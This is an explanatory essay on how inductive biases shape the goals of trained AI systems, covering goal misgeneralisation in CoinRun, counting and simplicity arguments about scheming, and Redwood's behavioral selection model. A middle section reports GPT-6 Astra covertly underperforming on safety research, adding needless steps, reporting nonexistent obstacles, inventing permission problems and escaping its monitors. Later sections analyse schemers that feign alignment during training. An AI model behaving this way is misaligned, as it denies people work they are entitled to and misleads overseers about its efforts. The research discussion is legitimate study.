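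One objection is that fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour that post-training added, without selecting anything. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding safety alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that initially behaved better deteriorated more, which fits erosion, though they note that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The strongest evidence against erosion is that when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the standard version.

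Critics also doubt that there is a single character to select. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, so its values may be a mix that nobody intended. The context-dependent models that Dubiński and colleagues trained support this doubt, since a few words in the prompt can give one model an entirely different character.

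*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher can pass skills, not just character, to a student through unrelated data. In one case the data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, and in another the student learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. The researchers found no system prompt that got the same performance from the original model. Selecting a persona cannot explain the second result, because pretraining text contains no speaker who knows that random network's outputs. Shared starting weights can explain it, since the theorem applies to any change in the teacher.

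The persona view therefore helps explain changes of tone and values, but it is too vague to yield firm predictions. It does not specify how likely each character was before fine-tuning, or how strongly a given dataset favours one over another, so almost any outcome of the experiment on musical tastes would have been consistent with it.

### An outcome that OpenAI did not predict

In September 2026, OpenAI said its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol after improvements to everything from the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI's own researchers had found that when Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not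 exist. One project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the team switched to another model.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* is OpenAI's investigation, published in November and quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In matched coding tests, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like research on making models more capable. Sol showed essentially no gap. The monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the sessions that staff had complained about, which helps explain how Astra could look better on the earlier test.

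The two versions of each task differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings. Leaving out every run in which Astra openly refused, or wrote in its reasoning that it would hold back, reduced the gap only from 6 points to 4.7. Leaving out every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety work, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Adding an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggests that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an outright refusal. If so, this is another case of earlier training affecting how a model handles similar tasks.

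The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not determine exactly why. IT之家 reports that one grader used in that stage gave relatively good marks to answers that quietly withheld help, though OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the gap. The investigators also suspected a fine-tuning dataset that made models more likely to invent permission problems and stop work. Subtracting that dataset's effect on the weights from the finished model closed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone could have produced it.

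## What inductive biases imply about the goals of trained systems

OpenAI could measure how badly GPT-6 Astra did on safety research, but could not fully establish why. This is a general difficulty, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose one model does careful work because it aims to be useful, and another because careful work keeps its developers from retraining it. Both earn the same reward in training, but they may behave very differently once nobody can retrain them. The training data does not distinguish between the two goals, so inductive bias determines which one the model learns, just as it determined whether a classifier used colour or shape.

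### An agent that ran past the coin

The clearest experiments use video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. An agent trying to go right would therefore earn the same reward as one trying to get the coin, however much the levels varied in other ways.

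When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The behaviour was consistent across random seeds, so the training set-up reliably favoured learning to go right.

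A success rate alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, the trained agent touched the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent touched it in 55.50%, since an agent can hit the coin by accident on its way through. The 3.63-point difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. An agent that ignored the coin but still hit it 59% of the time would miss the reward in only about 0.8% of all levels (41% of 2%), so a slight penalty on the wrong goal had a large effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later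 collected coins anywhere. The training data also fitted the rule "collect coins near the right-hand end", but the agents learned the more general rule.

Variety helped less in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, much as the image classifiers relied on colour rather than shape.

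Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals, or proxies, that are simpler than the intended goal or easier to make progress on. In one game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The agent trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless.

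Even in systems this small, the goal isn't obvious. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them, which fits the goal "be at the wall". But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right" instead.

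### The counting argument

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced AI system might do well in training as a way to gain power later, and calls such a system a schemer. A schemer has to do three things that the CoinRun agent does not: understand that it is in training, care about something beyond the current training episode, and conclude that earning reward now will help.

According to the counting argument, more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward in training, because a schemer can do so with a wider range of goals. If training rewards gold coins, a non-schemer that earns high reward must want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because any of these could give it a reason to collect gold coins for now. The strict version of the argument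 is that, other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith hesitates over that last step, because training may favour one kind of system regardless of how many of each kind are possible. Similarly, a town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which scheming deserves substantial probability because so many goals could lead to it, unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that coherently pursues goals and understands its situation, and describes this number as a gut estimate.

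The argument is easier to assess as a product of two ratios:

odds of a schemer = (schemer goals ÷ other goals) × (average probability of a schemer goal ÷ average probability of another goal).

Here "goals" means goals that lead to high reward. Counting shows only how many schemer goals there are for every other goal. Each schemer goal could still be less likely to result from training, by enough to cancel their greater number. In Carlsmith's example, there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal. If training halved the relative probability of schemer goals at each step, the odds would be even after 100 steps, and large training runs have far more steps than that. The example does not show that training does this.

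The first ratio also depends on whether scheming would work. A schemer plays along with training so that its goal survives. But once it plays along, its behaviour no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so further training could let that goal drift, and playing along would fail to protect it. Carlsmith credits this objection to Katja Grace and considers it a real reason to doubt the usual account of scheming.

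### The same argument applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which applies the same reasoning to overfitting. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that overfit.

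The networks that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples show that this conclusion is false. The argument also implies that wider networks should do worse, because they can represent more functions, but they usually do better. One cannot reply that training is unable to find the bad solutions, because the poisoned networks learned them.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of 50%. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). The probability that the chord is longer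 than a side of the triangle is:

- 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random
- 1/2 if one picks a random radius and then a random point along it for the chord to cross at right angles
- 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Choosing a chord of a circle "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the sampling method. Similarly, the training set-up determines how likely a trained network is to have each possible goal.

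It may be possible to accept the count of goals while rejecting the count of functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain other variables. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" whose contents drove everything else it did, we might then be justified in counting goals but not behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is only a summary of behaviour, and that a general-purpose planner with a replaceable goal would waste capacity on things its task never requires.

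The mismatch between the CoinRun agent's actor and critic fits this view. But Carlsmith replied that people do act on explicit goals. Someone who wants to go to New York buys a ticket for that reason, and a sufficiently capable AI might plan this way too. The CoinRun agent plays only one simple game, so results from it can't show whether such an AI would.

### What to count

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the post on path dependence, accepts that counting functions gives absurd results but argues that the right count was always of algorithms or settings of the weights. Random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones, so such a count does not imply that networks overfit.

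A comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* explains why counting programs already favours simple rules. Suppose that every program is 20 bits long. A rule that takes 10 bits to specify leaves 10 bits free, so 1,024 programs implement it. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves 5 bits free, so only 32 programs implement it.

In the version of the colour-and-shape classifier with the stronger colour input, the estimated probability of learning "go by colour" depends on what is counted. Four rules fit the training data, so counting rules gives 25%. Counting the random weight settings that fit, as Hubinger does, gives about 70%. Training from small starting weights gives 100%. Hubinger's count is closer to that result than the count of rules is, but it leaves out the optimiser's effect.

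Hubinger also conceded that nobody understands the weights of large networks well enough to count the settings that produce deceptive systems. Belrose replied that the claim "more weight settings produce schemers than honest systems" is then empirical and could easily be false. Belrose suggested basing the count on the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks. Hubinger agreed that this would be a good kind of counting argument, but thought it would be hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties.

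Carlsmith defended the hazy version differently. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Bob ate at one of them. It is reasonable to guess that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Now suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has ten cinemas for every golf course. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he went to the cinema, but that mistake gives us little reason to change our guess about the restaurant. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit counts against scheming only if it reveals a bias that also disfavours schemers. A schemer need not resemble an overfitted network, because it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

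This reply counters the claim that counting provides no evidence, but the hazy argument remains weak. Carlsmith's guess about dinner is reasonable because people know a lot about how diners choose restaurants, whereas nobody knows nearly as much about which long-term goals training produces. A comment on *Counting arguments in AI safety* objects that nearly every way of dividing up the possibilities gives friendly goals a tiny share. The author answers that this is another counting argument, and compares it to one about evolution. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times.

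Commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also disagree about what CoinRun shows. One takes the success of varying the coin's position as evidence that networks learn the intended goal once the data rules out the obvious proxy, since the vast number of strange goals that also fit the varied levels are more complicated than "get the coin". Another replies that CoinRun agents can't scheme. Moving the coin penalises an agent whose goal is to go right, but not one whose goal is to make paperclips and which collects coins because it knows it is in training. The fix therefore works on ordinary misgeneralisation, but CoinRun doesn't test whether it works on schemers.

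### Simple goals

According to the simplicity argument for scheming, training might favour schemers because their goals can be simpler. Many goals can motivate scheming, so a training process that favours simplicity could pick a very simple one, while a system that isn't scheming needs a goal close to what training rewards. Carlsmith thinks the difference in simplicity is tiny, because any capable system must already represent ideas such as honesty and reward to understand the world, and the only added complexity is in pointing to one of them as the goal. If a system has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. At one weight per bit, a label would take 50 weights in a model that has a trillion.

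Scheming also requires extra computation, because the system has to work out that it should play along and keep checking whether to stop. Carlsmith supposes that a network can take at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that deciding to play along uses ten of them, or 0.1%. Even on a more cautious estimate, a simpler goal saves only about a millionth of the weights, a share 1,000 times smaller. Carlsmith therefore guesses that a direct comparison favours non-schemers, and that schemers are most likely to arise if training happens to produce a suitable goal early and gets stuck with it. How likely that is depends on how path-dependent training is.

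Carlsmith acknowledges that these figures are illustrations. They compare a share of the weights with a share of the steps, and nobody knows how much each matters relative to the other in training. The extra steps also seem to matter less for models that reason at length before they answer, since ten steps are a negligible part of a long chain of reasoning.

Belrose and Pope argue that known inductive biases make scheming unlikely. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with scheming. They also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at long chains of if-then reasoning. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

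Neural networks are biased towards slowly varying functions, but researchers have mostly measured this on simple inputs such as pixels and strings of bits, so the results are weak evidence about a language model's plans. Models fine-tuned on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish learned to behave badly in response to a small cue. This shows that the bias doesn't reliably prevent such behaviour, though the training data contained the pattern, so the behaviour may not arise by itself. The point about shallow networks is also less persuasive for models that can write out intermediate steps.

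Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make another argument based on simplicity, which needs neither a schemer nor a large number of goals. Even if the training data amounts to a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and only the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss, a rough rule that gets most cases right could still be much simpler than the full set of values. By the crossover calculation, a Bayesian learner with limited data would then favour the rough rule. Compressing a model to run on a phone could make this worse, because compression typically trades some accuracy for simplicity.

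The maze experiment looks like a small case of this. Once the cheese could be anywhere in a region, going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy, but the agent still relied on location. There might be another reason for this, for example that the agent learned to use location first and training ended too soon. Langosco and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either solution.

The crossover is somewhat reassuring, because with enough data the more accurate solution is preferred. But there would be no crossover between a schemer and an honest system with exactly the same training loss. The formula would distinguish them only by their local learning coefficients, and more data would strengthen the preference for whichever has the lower one. A simpler goal would tend to lower a schemer's coefficient, and the extra reasoning that scheming requires would tend to raise it, but nobody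 has measured which effect is larger.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about patterns that a model learns correctly. Gaining resources and keeping options open help with almost any goal, so data about the world contains many examples of both. A model might also learn that people often make worse decisions than it does, and come to sideline them while leaving them formally in charge. These dangers are plausible, but the paper does not measure how strongly training favours them.

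### Predicting motives from what training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, December 2025) takes a more recent approach, which starts from the behaviour that training reinforces. It proposes that an AI will tend to have motivations that lead it to behave in ways that cause those motivations to be selected. In reinforcement learning, the selected behaviour is whatever earns high reward.

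Several motivations pass this test. A system may seek reward for its own sake, scheme for a long-term goal, or have a jumble of habits that happen to score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains that reward-seeking is a natural candidate because the goal is simple and pursuing it takes no unnecessary planning. The same is true of closely related goals, which the post groups as fitness-seeking.

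Selection changes the relative influence of two goals only if they earn different amounts of reward. Suppose that intended goals start with 90% of the influence over a system's behaviour, reward-seeking with 9% and scheming with 1%. In each round of training, influence grows in proportion to reward, and intended goals earn 10% less than reward-seeking because the grader sometimes rewards the wrong thing. After 100 rounds, intended goals have almost no influence left. If scheming earns as much as reward-seeking, the ratio of reward-seeking to scheming is still 9 to 1. If the extra planning reduces scheming's reward by 1%, the ratio grows to about 25 to 1.

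So selection removes motivations that earn less reward, and the starting proportions determine which of the rest prevail. Those proportions are the inductive bias, which Mallen and Shlegeris include in their model as "priors" but cannot calculate. The model still makes one part of the dispute testable, because researchers can measure how much reward a kind of behaviour earns and how often a grader rewards the wrong thing.

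*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post from 2026, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. It also names a serious omission from the model: capable systems may reflect on their motivations and change them. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* raises the further problem that selection continues if a system keeps learning after release, which blurs the line between training and deployment.

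If the persona selection model is right, fine-tuning chooses among characters from the pretraining text, so an argument that counts possible goals should not count long-term goals in general. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals that belong to no character. It also says that longer post-training could make models less like characters, and the scale of post-training rose substantially during 2025.

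### What each side would need to measure

The ideal experiment would train many systems, sort them by goal and count each group, as Mingard and colleagues did for functions. Sorting is easy in CoinRun, because one can move the coin and see whether the agent still goes to it. But a schemer that recognised such a test would behave well and be put in the wrong group.

Langosco and colleagues tested a formal method for deciding whether behaviour is goal-directed. They compared two explanations of an agent's route through a small grid, that it was heading for some square or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. The method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent which went to the wrong square had a goal, and about 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. The method needs a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and the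 calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

People who expect scheming would need to specify a distribution over networks that resembles real training, and show that schemers make up a large share of the networks that earn high reward. So far, they have only an intuition that the goals that would lead to scheming are numerous. People who dismiss scheming have good evidence that training does not choose functions uniformly, but they also rely on intuition to get from there to 0.1%. To support that estimate, they would need to identify a bias, measure it in models capable of scheming, and show that it disfavours schemers. The 0.1% is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, which assumes a system that already has coherent goals and understands its situation.

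Researchers could measure some of the missing quantities. Carlsmith suggests that they deliberately build models that scheme and study them, and that they give models apparent opportunities to misbehave. If scheming takes extra reasoning, researchers could test whether scheming models lose more reward than honest models trained on the same tasks when both have less time to think.
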